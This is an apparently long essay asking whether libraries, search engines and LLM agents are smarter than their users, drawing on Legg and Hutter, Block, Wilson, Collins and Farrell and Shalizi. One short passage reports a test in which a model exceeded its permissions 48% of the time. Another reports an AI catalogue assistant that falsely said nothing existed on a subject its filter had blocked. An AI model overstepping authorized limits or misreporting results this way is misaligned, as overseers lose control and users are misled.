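Legg and Hutter looked for what existing definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, for them, is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, an exam or a job. They turned the sentence into a formula:

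Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
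- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), with a capital upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which an IQ test would mark wrong.

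They illustrate the set-up with a game in which the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads. To keep the sum small enough to do by hand, suppose there are only three environments, each a match of 1,000 rounds in which every right guess earns a thousandth of a point. In one match the coins are fair, in another they land heads 90% of the time, and in the third they land tails 90% of the time. Suppose too that the shortest program is 3 bits long for the fair match and 5 bits for each of the others, though real programs would be much longer. The weights are then 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32.

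| Match | Weight | Always guesses 1 | Always guesses 2 | Watches and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mostly heads | 1/32 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mostly tails | 1/32 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Υ | | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.113 |

The player who always guesses 2 comes last over all three matches, but wins the one where heads are common, narrowly beating the player who had to spend a few rounds learning this.

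Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Deep Blue would score lower than a crude program that keeps a record of which actions have led to reward, because the crude program can learn a little of almost any simple game. A library catalogue has the same limitation. If we treat it as an agent whose actions are lists of books, it would earn plenty of reward wherever such lists are rewarded and very little elsewhere.

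Nobody can calculate the Υ of anything, since no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would score very highly, because much of the human brain is set up for signals from the human senses. ARC-AGI-3 gives a rough idea of how an LLM agent might score, but it has a limited set of games, and its designers chose games that people can solve.

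### Getting the better of someone

Being smarter than someone can also mean being able to outmanoeuvre them. When two parties want different things, the smarter one foresees what the other will do and gets its way. This meaning matters most to people who worry about AI systems with aims of their own.

A library has no aims and takes no actions, so it cannot outmanoeuvre a reader. If a dishonest book misleads a reader, or a censor does so by removing books, the author or censor has outmanoeuvred the reader. Likewise, if a search engine puts a paying customer's page first, the company is using the ranking to pursue its own interests. Deep Blue did outmanoeuvre Kasparov, but only at chess.

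LLM agents are harder to place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that can overstep a limit has some of what it needs to outwit the person who set it, though the two aren't the same.

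### A machine that looks up every answer

These meanings all judge a system mainly by how well it performs. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that performance can never be enough. He had in mind the Turing test, in which a judge types messages to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagined a large and clever team that lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. Each time the judge answers, the machine narrows the list to conversations that match everything so far, picks one of those and types its next sentence. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though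 its replies make sense whatever the judge types, and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that this person can play chess.

Block's machine is in effect a library of conversations with a perfect catalogue. It is also impossibly large. LLMs divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If there are 50,000 different tokens, the number of possible texts of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, is

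50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most possible texts are gibberish, and the machine could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might type. But if the judge types half of the tokens, that still leaves about 10²³⁵ possibilities (50,000⁵⁰). For a whole hour of meaningful conversation, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

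The main reply to Block starts from these numbers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion. On this view, a system that converses sensibly without an impossibly large table must be doing something cleverer than looking things up, and that may be all that intelligence is. Block answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so his machine need only be logically possible. He adds that anyone who requires sensible replies to come from an efficient process has already conceded his main claim, that it matters how a system produces its replies.

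Block's answer works as a point about definitions, but it doesn't refute the reply as a point about evidence, because nobody will ever encounter his machine. When a real system of modest size gives good answers to questions no one prepared it for, a complete table of answers can't be the explanation.

Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block for another reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a judge wouldn't need to examine how the machine works inside.

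An LLM is far too small to be Block's machine. The one in Frieder's system has 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), too few to store a separate reply to each of 10⁴⁷⁰ texts. But size alone doesn't rule out that an LLM is something like Chollet's table, which covers many situations and treats each new one like its nearest neighbour.

### Stored and active intelligence

Block's machine contains a great deal of thinking, all of which its programmers did beforehand. In *Mind in Science* (1981), the British psychologist Richard Gregory distinguished potential from kinetic intelligence, by analogy with potential and kinetic energy. Potential intelligence is what past problem-solving has left in knowledge and tools. Kinetic intelligence is the work of solving a problem that the stored answers don't cover. People need less kinetic intelligence when they have more potential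 intelligence available. For example, someone once had to work out how to join two blades into scissors, but a child can now cut out a paper star without solving that problem again.

A library is almost purely potential intelligence. A search engine does some work on each new query, but always the same kind. In the quiz question about airports, the pages Google had indexed supplied the potential intelligence, and the person who thought of going through the big American cities supplied the kinetic intelligence.

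The historian Jacques Barzun made a similar distinction in *The House of Intellect* (1959), which Shalizi quotes at length. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with its owner unless the owner gives it some lasting form. He called intellect "the capitalized and communal form of live intelligence". His example is the alphabet, which took a series of intelligent acts to invent. Millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, though intelligent, never did.

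Barzun's distinction is partly about ownership. Intellect is common property that people hand down, and it doesn't require any individual mind to be at work. Gregory's distinction depends on whether the problem still needs solving, and it allows a machine to have kinetic intelligence.

Using Barzun's terms, Shalizi expects LLMs to supply stored intellect and not creative intelligence, because they have learned nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes in what people write. This describes an LLM that drafts a job application fairly well, since thousands of people have written such letters. It describes less well an agent in ARC-AGI-3 or a model that helps to settle an open problem in mathematics. Trial and error is an old method that many people have written about, so Shalizi could attribute much of the result to stored intellect. But Frieder's system, not a person, had to apply that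 method to a new game.

### Four tools and six meanings

The table compares an ordinary user with a calculator, a library, a search engine and an LLM agent from late 2026. OpenAI published the scores for mathematics and computer use, and Faisal reports the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

| Smarter than the user at | Calculator | Library | Search engine | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
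| A bounded task | Yes: arithmetic | Yes: finding books on a subject | Yes: finding web pages | Yes, at many. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems |
| Many tasks | No | No | No | At a great many, but unevenly. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use |
| Learning new skills from little experience | No | No | No | Often, within a game. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning preserved. No, if all its training counts as experience |
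| Reaching goals in many environments | No | No | No | Perhaps. Nobody can compute the score for either |
| Outmanoeuvring someone | No | No | No, though its owner might | Possibly, in some settings |

The "we have managed before" argument starts from the claim that libraries and search engines are already smarter than their users. This is true if "smarter" means holding more knowledge or doing better at a bounded task, and false on the other four meanings. So the argument applies to LLMs only as far as they are stores of knowledge or tools for bounded tasks, as when someone asks for the date of a battle. An LLM agent that is given a goal, a web browser and several hours to work uses abilities that no library has ever had, and centuries of experience with libraries are little help in predicting the results.

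The argument that neither a library nor an LLM is smart needs a meaning of "smart" that excludes both. The ability to learn new skills was a good candidate in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't work out Gopnik's block-lighting machines. LLM agents can now work out unfamiliar games, so that meaning excludes them only if all their training counts as experience. A defender of the argument can still follow Block and hold that an LLM gives good answers in the wrong way, or follow Barzun and hold that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote its training text. Either way, the argument depends on how an LLM produces its answers, which test scores alone can't settle.

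## Does the skill belong to the tool or to the person using it?

Whether a library is smarter than its reader can depend on whether the reader is using it. In the earlier example of 40 books about hair, the barber named 10, and the catalogue listed 36 along with 14 irrelevant books. If each book about hair adds a point and each irrelevant book subtracts one, the catalogue scores 22 and the barber scores 10. If the barber uses the catalogue, crosses out the 14 irrelevant books, and adds two that it missed, the barber's score rises to 38.

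| | Books about hair | Other books | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Catalogue alone | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Barber with catalogue | 38 | 0 | 38 |

The catalogue does better than the barber alone, but worse than the barber using a catalogue. The middle row slightly overstates what the catalogue can do by itself, since a person had to type "hair".

The barber's knowledge raised the score from 22 to 38. A reader who knew nothing about hair would score 22, the same as the catalogue, by keeping the whole list, and would average about 16 by crossing out 14 titles at random.

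A search engine may not outperform a person working alone. When the titles of its first hits were used as answers to quiz-show clues, they were right about 20% of the time, far less often than a typical contestant.

### Two views of a to-do list

In *Cognitive Artifacts* (1991), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished two views of tools that store or work on information. On the system view, an outside observer sees the person and the tool together perform better than the person did alone. On the personal view, the tool has given the person a different task.

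Someone with a to-do list forgets fewer errands, so on the system view the list improves memory. But the person's own memory is no better than before. Instead of keeping ten errands in mind, the person has to write them down, remember to look at the list, and work out what a hurried note means.

Norman still valued such tools. In *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of a later book, he wrote that "the power of the unaided mind is highly overrated" and that people's real powers come from the aids they invent. If he is right, the barber with no catalogue, notes or books is an odd standard for judging a library, because hardly anyone works without such aids.

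On the system view, a reader with a catalogue finds nearly every book about hair in a few minutes. On the personal view, the work looks like this:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The reader, sometimes with a librarian's help |
| Choosing the search terms | The reader, helped by the cataloguers' subject headings |
| Matching the terms to records | The catalogue |
| Choosing a source | The reader, from the titles and descriptions |
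| Drawing a conclusion | The reader, after reading the source |

The catalogue does only the matching, which is the one step a library does better than its reader. The reader no longer has to walk along every shelf, but still has four other jobs to do.

Choosing the right question can be hard. *Did you mean..?* (2025), a librarian's blog post, describes the "reference interview", in which a librarian asks a few gentle questions to find out what a reader actually wants. Someone who asks for books on Spain may want to know how the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 began, and someone who asks for Charles Dickens may have confused him with Charles Darwin and want an introduction to evolution. A catalogue could list all of Dickens's novels for the second reader, with perfect recall and precision, without helping them.

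### Wilson's two kinds of power

Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who had also worked as a librarian at Berkeley, distinguished two abilities in his book *Two Kinds of Power* (1968). Descriptive power is the ability to line up all the writings that fit a description, whether or not they are any good. Exploitative power is the ability to make the best use of writings for one's own purposes.

A reader can have descriptive power without exploitative power, or the reverse. Someone with a list of every 2004 article that has "hair" in its title has full descriptive power over those articles, but may have no idea which one explains why leg hair stops growing. A friend who happens to remember the right article gives the reader exploitative power without any list.

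As White explains in *Patrick Wilson*, Wilson also distinguished two kinds of helper. An "aid" knows how catalogues and bibliographies work and can produce the titles under a heading. A "consultant" has read the literature and can say where to start, or whether starting is worthwhile. Wilson's 1957 bibliography of South Asia offers both kinds of help. It has 41 pages of titles, mostly without comment, and a three-page introduction that recommends Nehru's *Discovery of India* to anyone who means to read only one book on India. If a reader found Nehru too long, a consultant could suggest the most useful chapters or a shorter history.

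Wilson thought of librarians mostly as aids, though he knew some were experts in a subject. Librarians could pass on reviews and reading lists, but they generally didn't judge for themselves whether a book was accurate. He said libraries contain "at least as much misinformation as information", and that the problem is telling them apart.

Descriptive power is close to a bounded task, because anyone can check whether a listed article dates from 2004. Exploitative power has no such test, because a recommendation may have been good even if the reader got nothing out of the book, and another book might have been better even if the reader enjoyed it. So a library that beats its reader at a bounded task does so through descriptive power. That is little evidence of whether it beats the reader at getting some good out of books, which is usually why people go to a library.

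### Who repairs the mistakes?

An eight-digit calculator that drops any further digits gives 7 ÷ 11 × 11 as 6.9999996. The user reads this as 7 and may not notice the correction. In *Artificial Experts*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that many of the apparent abilities of machines depend on this kind of help. People choose the sum, put it into a form the machine can handle, and overlook or correct its errors, then credit the machine with the whole performance. Sanghi and Dowe did similar work for their IQ-test program when they retyped the questions.

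The argument also applies to books. A reader skips over misprints and understands that "recently" in a book from 1920 doesn't mean last year, but the book can't correct a reader who has misunderstood a sentence.

Collins pressed the point against the philosopher Andy Clark in *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?* (2008), an exchange they published with the psychologist Jeff Shrager. Clark had written that people's brains "dovetail" with their tools. Collins replied that a dovetail joint is symmetrical, whereas he could adapt to his computer but it couldn't adapt to him. When something went wrong between them, he always had to fix it.

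Clark was defending an idea from "The Extended Mind", his 1998 paper with David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because he always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. On their view, the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

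A library would rarely qualify, since readers have to travel to it and shouldn't trust everything in it. A phone with a search engine comes closer. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* discusses the possibility that, if online information counted in the same way as Otto's notes, the phone's owner might become a "super-sized knower" who already knows nearly everything on Wikipedia. Some philosophers accept this, but it is strange to say of someone who has never heard of most of the subjects.

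The main objection to the extended mind, which Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have pressed, is that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A mathematician may be unable to finish a proof without a pencil, but the pencil does none of the thinking. Otto's notebook could likewise lie outside his mind, even if he depends on it completely.

Clark's reply to Collins answers part of this objection. He grants that the relation between people and tools is lopsided, but says the same is true of people and their own body parts. Clark can put a plaster on his index finger and could survive losing it, but the finger can't repair him or survive without him. So a tool's inability to repair its user doesn't rule it out as part of the user, though this doesn't show that notebooks or phones are parts of anyone.

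A library doesn't outdo a reader who uses it well, whether it is part of the reader's mind or a separate tool. If it can become part of the reader's mind, it can't outdo the reader, just as Inga's memory can't outdo Inga. If it remains a separate tool, it does one step of a job that the reader directs.

### Whose knowledge do people think it is?

Users can correct a tool's mistakes only if they notice where their own knowledge stops. Ward (2013), in *One with the Cloud*, suggests that libraries make this easy. A reader who has driven to the library and searched the card catalogue and the shelves can hardly think they already knew the answer. Google is often faster than a person's own memory, so they may never notice that they didn't know.

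In the best-known early study, published in *Science* in 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner ran four experiments. In one, people typed statements into a computer. Half thought the computer would save the statements and half thought it would erase them, and the second group remembered more. In another, people remembered where to find a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

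A different experiment from the same paper has not held up. People answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to identify the colour of a word while keeping a six-digit number in mind. After hard questions, they were especially slow when the word was related to computers, such as "Google". The researchers concluded that being stuck for an answer had made people think of the internet, which distracted them from the colour.

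Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment with 234 people and reported in 2018 that they had found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had repeated the words too often, shown a new number only once per block of words, and used outdated computer terms from 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, addressed these objections by using newer words, showing each of them once, and giving a new number before every word. Among the 89 people in the analysis, internet words took 71 milliseconds longer than other words after easy questions (901 against 830) and 4 milliseconds less after hard ones (821 against 825). If anything, this is the reverse of the original result. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

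That experiment tested whether people think of the internet. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil examined a separate question, whether people take the internet's knowledge for their own. Fisher reports that they ran nine experiments. In the basic design, some people searched online for explanations, such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, and the searchers rated themselves higher than the others did.

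Reading more about zips can't easily explain this effect. In one version of the experiment, people who had searched rated their knowledge higher than people who had simply seen the same web page. WNYC's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* lists several other versions. The effect persisted when filters blocked all relevant results, and when the question had no answer online, such as how wheat fields affect the weather. When asked which of seven brain scans looked most like their own brain, the searchers picked the one with the most activity. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the basic effect in four experiments.

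People who rate their own knowledge may be thinking of what they could do with a phone. Fisher's team reworded the question to rule this out. Adrian Ward went further in a 2021 paper by asking people for predictions he could check.

*People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes Ward's eight experiments. In the simplest, people answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google, then rated themselves on statements such as "I am smart" and "I have a better memory than most people", which are quoted in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021). Google users got more answers right, but they were also more confident in their own memory. In later experiments, Google users predicted higher scores for themselves on a second test, to be taken without Google. When Ward gave people that test, the Google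 users did no better than the others.

Several of the experiments looked for the cause:

- Ward told some people who had worked without Google that they had got eight out of ten. Those who believed him were about as confident as the Google users. So people seem to treat a score they got with Google much like a score they earned themselves.
- When people had to write down their own answer before searching, their confidence and their predictions were lower than those of ordinary Google users.
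- A version of Google that took 25 seconds to show its results didn't raise people's confidence at all.
- With easy questions, Google made no difference to how people judged themselves.

In the last experiment, people answered 50 questions and later saw them again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each question, they said whether they had answered it from memory, had looked it up, or had never seen it. People who had used Google were more likely to say they had answered from memory when they had looked the answer up than people whom Ward had sent straight to the right Wikipedia page. Both groups had found the same answers, but a Wikipedia article surrounds the answer with other material that shows it came from an outside source. A book probably does this too, though Ward didn't test one.

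Libraries may share some of the problem. *Too humble for words* reviews studies in which people rated their own grasp of a natural phenomenon higher after learning that experts understood it, even though no search engine was involved. People seem to take some credit for what their community knows, and a fast tool may strengthen that existing habit.

### The same question with LLMs

An LLM's answer is as quick as Google's and often reads like something the user might have written. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The AI was ChatGPT, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The participants scored three points higher than a norm population but overestimated their scores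 by four points. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

These people misjudged how well they had done with the AI, whereas Ward's participants misjudged how well they would do without Google. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to Ward's question because its 704 participants predicted how many of six questions they would get right without help. No group was overconfident on average. People who had worked without AI beat their predictions by an average of 0.93 of a question, and those who had used AI with no added feedback beat theirs by 0.53. This difference points the same way as Ward's results, but the differences among the study's five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

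So there is fairly good evidence that people overrate work they have done with an LLM, but little so far that they mistake its knowledge for their own. The design of the program also matters. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways for students to work with an LLM. Students who wrote explanations for their future selves judged their own understanding most accurately, though they found the work harder. They had to find out what they knew, as did Ward's participants who wrote down an answer before searching.

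Users can also trust a tool too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

### The steps an LLM takes over

Someone who asks an LLM why head hair keeps growing still chooses the question, but the model takes over most of the other steps in the catalogue search. The user doesn't need to think of a subject heading, and if the LLM can search the web, it writes its own queries. It chooses which pages to use, or answers from its training without consulting any. Then it writes the conclusion. The user still has to decide whether to believe it and whether it answers what they wanted to know.

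An agent can also generate some of the questions. Given the quiz clue about the two airports, it can go through the big American cities without being told to, so the user may supply only the goal.

In Wilson's terms, an LLM acts as a consultant. *Did you mean..?* objects that AI companies have tried to combine Wilson's two powers without the precision that description requires. A catalogue returns everything that fits a description, while an LLM returns what is most probable, and in the post's words chatbots are "just guessing". The complaint is fair when an LLM lists the 2004 articles on hair from memory, but weaker when it sends the query to a database. Wilson also thought that even a human consultant could offer only a best guess about what to read, so guessing alone doesn't disqualify an LLM from the role.

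LLMs also make some of the repairs that Collins said people always had to make. They can usually interpret a misspelt question, and may ask a reader who wants Dickens's theory of evolution whether they mean Darwin's. In 2008 Collins thought that no existing machine could learn from a community as people do, and he urged AI researchers to build a "culture sucker" that could. He also believed that people become fluent in a community's language only by taking part in its spoken life, however much they read, but LLMs have since become fluent largely by training on written text.

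When a model takes over a step, its user may not see that the step has gone wrong. *Did you mean..?* reports that when librarians tried AI research assistants for library catalogues, a search for "Tulsa race riot" could return nothing because a content filter blocked the topic. One assistant reported that it couldn't find anything, as if the library had no books on the subject, though a reader using the ordinary catalogue would have seen them.

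Libraries have outdone their readers at one step, while readers still chose the search terms, picked the source and read it themselves. The "we have managed before" argument relies on experience with such readers, but an LLM user may do none of this. Suppose an LLM gives the barber a finished list of 38 books about hair that misses two. If the barber remembers one of the two, the barber and the LLM together still do better than the LLM alone. A reader who knows nothing about hair can only accept the list or make it worse.

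## Is a large language model a new kind of library?

An LLM can do most of a reader's work and still be a kind of library if everything in its answers comes from what other people have written. The best argument for calling it a kind of library starts with how it produces text.

### A library of three sentences

Suppose a library holds only three sentences:

1. head hair grows for years
2. leg hair grows for months
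3. head lice live for weeks

A reader can find any of these sentences with a catalogue of this library. A search for "hair" returns the first two, and a search for "head" returns the first and third. A search for "leg lice" returns nothing, because no sentence contains both words.

A language model stores probabilities instead of sentences. A very simple one, known as a bigram model, chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. Building it takes nothing but counting. Two of the three sentences start with "head", so the model starts with "head" two thirds of the time. The next word is "hair" in one of those sentences and "lice" in the other, so each gets a probability of 1/2. Three different words follow "for", so each gets 1/3. Multiplying these numbers along a sentence gives its probability:

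P(head hair grows for years) = 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/9

The model can write nine sentences, each with a probability of 1/9. Six of them are new, such as "head lice live for years". All six are grammatical, but most are false because when the model chooses the word after "for", it no longer has any record of whether the sentence is about hair or lice.

A longer memory helps up to a point:

| Words of memory | Sentences it can write | Share of output that is new | Probability of the whole library |
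|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2/3 | 1/729 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/108 |
| 4 | 3 | None | 1/27 |

The last column gives the product of the probabilities of the three stored sentences, the kind of number that training on text maximizes. The model with a four-word memory scores best of the three, but it only reproduces the stored sentences. It can't continue the words "leg lice live for", because nothing in the library starts that way.

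Statisticians deal with such gaps by smoothing, which means borrowing from similar cases. One way to do it is

p(w | c) = Σ K(c, cᵢ) × [wᵢ = w] / Σ K(c, cᵢ)

Here c is the new context, the cᵢ are the contexts in the library, and wᵢ is the word that came after cᵢ. K measures how similar two contexts are, and the square bracket is 1 if wᵢ is the word w and 0 if it isn't. If K counts the words that match in the same position, "leg lice live for" scores 3 against "head lice live for", 2 against "leg hair grows for" and 1 against "head hair grows for". The next word is then "weeks" with probability 3/6, "months" with 2/6 and "years" with 1/6. The most likely result, "leg lice live for weeks", is a sensible guess that appears nowhere in the library.

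An LLM does something similar on a vast scale. Shalizi points out that "attention", a central part of current LLMs, is a form of this smoothing. An LLM learns its measure of similarity during training, so it can treat "scalp" and "head" as near neighbours, and it works with contexts of thousands of words. Smoothing also determines which differences the model ignores, which is one reason the model loses information. Shalizi is astonished that such models can do so much, and he suspects that quite different ways of estimating the probabilities might work too with the same resources. His argument depends only on LLMs being probability models of text.

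The catalogue and the smoothed model are both built entirely from three sentences. The catalogue returns only sentences that someone wrote, but the smoothed model can produce "leg lice live for weeks", which nobody wrote.

### Print, markets and card catalogues

Farrell and colleagues gave the continuity view its best-known academic statement in *Science* in March 2025. They group large models with Gopnik's cultural technologies, such as print and internet search, and also with social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and democracies. Social technologies condense what huge numbers of people know and want into something simple, like a price or an election result.

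Such summaries are lossy, so nobody can recover the details from them. In the paper's example, central banks before 2008 watched a few key variables, which seemed to keep the economy stable, but paid little attention to the housing market, where the next crisis was building. A large model likewise keeps the common patterns in its training text and drops much of the rest.

Library catalogues, search engines and Wikipedia summarize information, but the authors concede that large models "do not merely summarize" it. Large models also reorganize it, for example by turning a simple argument into flowery metaphors or ornate prose into plain language. So even on the authors' account, an LLM isn't simply a bigger library. They still treat it as continuous with older systems by comparing it to markets and bureaucracies, which have always done more than store and retrieve information.

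This makes the view more plausible but less comforting. People who say "we have managed before" usually have libraries and Google in mind, but markets have a much more mixed record. Proponents of the view accept this and say that classing LLMs as cultural technologies is a reason to expect a larger impact from them. Henry Farrell goes further in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quoting a 2010 essay by Shalizi. Some people expect a "Singularity", when technology outruns human understanding and control. Shalizi argues that it already happened in the industrial revolution, which brought technical growth that no one could forecast, upheaval in nearly every part of life, and vast impersonal systems that keep expanding.

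Many people still hear the view as an attempt to play AI down. Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, defends the term "cultural technology" but notes that it hasn't cheered anyone up. He compares LLMs with writing, which at first merely recorded speech but later made the novel, the index and the scientific paper possible. The idea has also reached people who test AI systems. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) is subtitled "Evaluating generative AI as a cultural technology".

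If LLMs aren't agents, we need to explain why they seem so much like them. Farrell and colleagues answer that people have always found it easier to think about large systems as characters. Storytellers passed on what they knew through figures like Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and a chatbot is the latest of these figures. Farrell and colleagues think that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's outputs.

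This is more than a figure of speech, because anyone with access to the model and its training text can estimate which documents contributed most to an output. The method, called influence functions, calculates how the probability of the output would change if a document counted slightly more in training. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), a set of lecture slides, shows an example from a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues and identifies the source as Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

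The slides also argue that generative AI is mechanized tradition, because it retrieves and combines information by formula, and formulas are traditions. Much of human culture is formulaic too, and Shalizi doesn't mean the word as an insult. A chemist knows where to find the reagents in a paper because every paper in the field follows the same plan. Recht (2026), in *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, treats one sentence from the talk as central: "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself." Shalizi has since referred readers of his blog, Three-Toed Sloth, to Recht's account in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) instead of writing up the talk himself.

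Recht also describes an experiment relevant to what formulas can do. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one trivial story about a man on a bus in 99 different styles. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 186 people to compare pieces from the English translation with versions by an AI and choose which caught the style better. People chose the AI's version 55% of the time without labels and 48% of the time with correct labels. When the labels were swapped, they chose the AI's version, now labelled as human, 62% of the time. Recht thinks little of surveys like this, but the unlabelled result is close to a tie with a well-known literary translation, as one would expect if a style is a set of habits that a model can learn from examples.

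The link between AI and social organization is older than LLMs. Shalizi retells a story from Herbert Simon's memoirs about the Logic Theorist, an early AI program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell to prove theorems in logic. Their computer was late, so one evening in January 1956 Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them an index card with either the rules for one part of the program or part of its memory. They proved the theorems by following the cards. Shalizi takes this as a sign that a computer program and a group of people at work can be the same kind of thing. But the story also weakens his case a little, because nobody in the room had to understand the proof. A system can therefore solve a problem that none of its parts is thinking about.

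### "AI as Social Technology" and its critics

Farrell and Shalizi developed the social half of the view in "AI as Social Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. Its main idea is the "coarse-graining", a simplified picture of something complicated. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough record of who would beat whom in a fight, so no monkey has to remember every encounter. Similarly, merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The elevator owners who bought the grain then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, which left farmers feeling robbed but struggling to explain how.

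In the paper's terms, an LLM is a coarse-graining of its training text, processed further to make it more natural to talk to and better at complex tasks. Farrell and Shalizi expect it to create winners and losers, as grain grades did, and to do worst with unusual cases. A human official who meets an odd case may come to understand the policy better, while an algorithm may apply the rule it has learned, possibly with great confidence.

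They also think that talk of superintelligence has already done harm. One of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American civil service, whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to be cut anyway.

*Compact*'s *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* largely agrees with the paper but criticizes it for never explaining why the technology industry believes in the Singularity. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity described four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only the fourth left people out of the result. *Compact* explains the success of that route with the Marxist theory that relations between people under capitalism come to look like things with a life of their own. This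 explanation may be right, but it doesn't affect the claim that LLMs are unlike agents.

A more serious problem is that the paper mostly assumes this claim. It openly states that it isn't trying to predict the future, and that it doesn't test its approach against rival accounts of AI, on the grounds that such a test would be biased in its own favour. The paper therefore gives readers a way of looking at LLMs more than a reason to think that the alternatives are wrong.

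People who accept the term "cultural technology" also disagree about what it means. Farrell sets out several versions in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Gopnik and her co-authors hold that culture is valuable because it carries information about the world that people have discovered by trying things. Leif Weatherby, in his book *Language Machines*, holds that the most important properties of language depend neither on its link to the world nor on anyone's intentions. If he is right, an LLM produces culture rather than passing it on secondhand, as a library does.

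### Libraries or librarians?

A photocopied sentence means something because the original did. It's less obvious where a new sentence from an LLM gets its meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald try to answer this on Gopnik's behalf and then raise a difficulty for her. They use "bibliotechnism" to mean the view that LLMs are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

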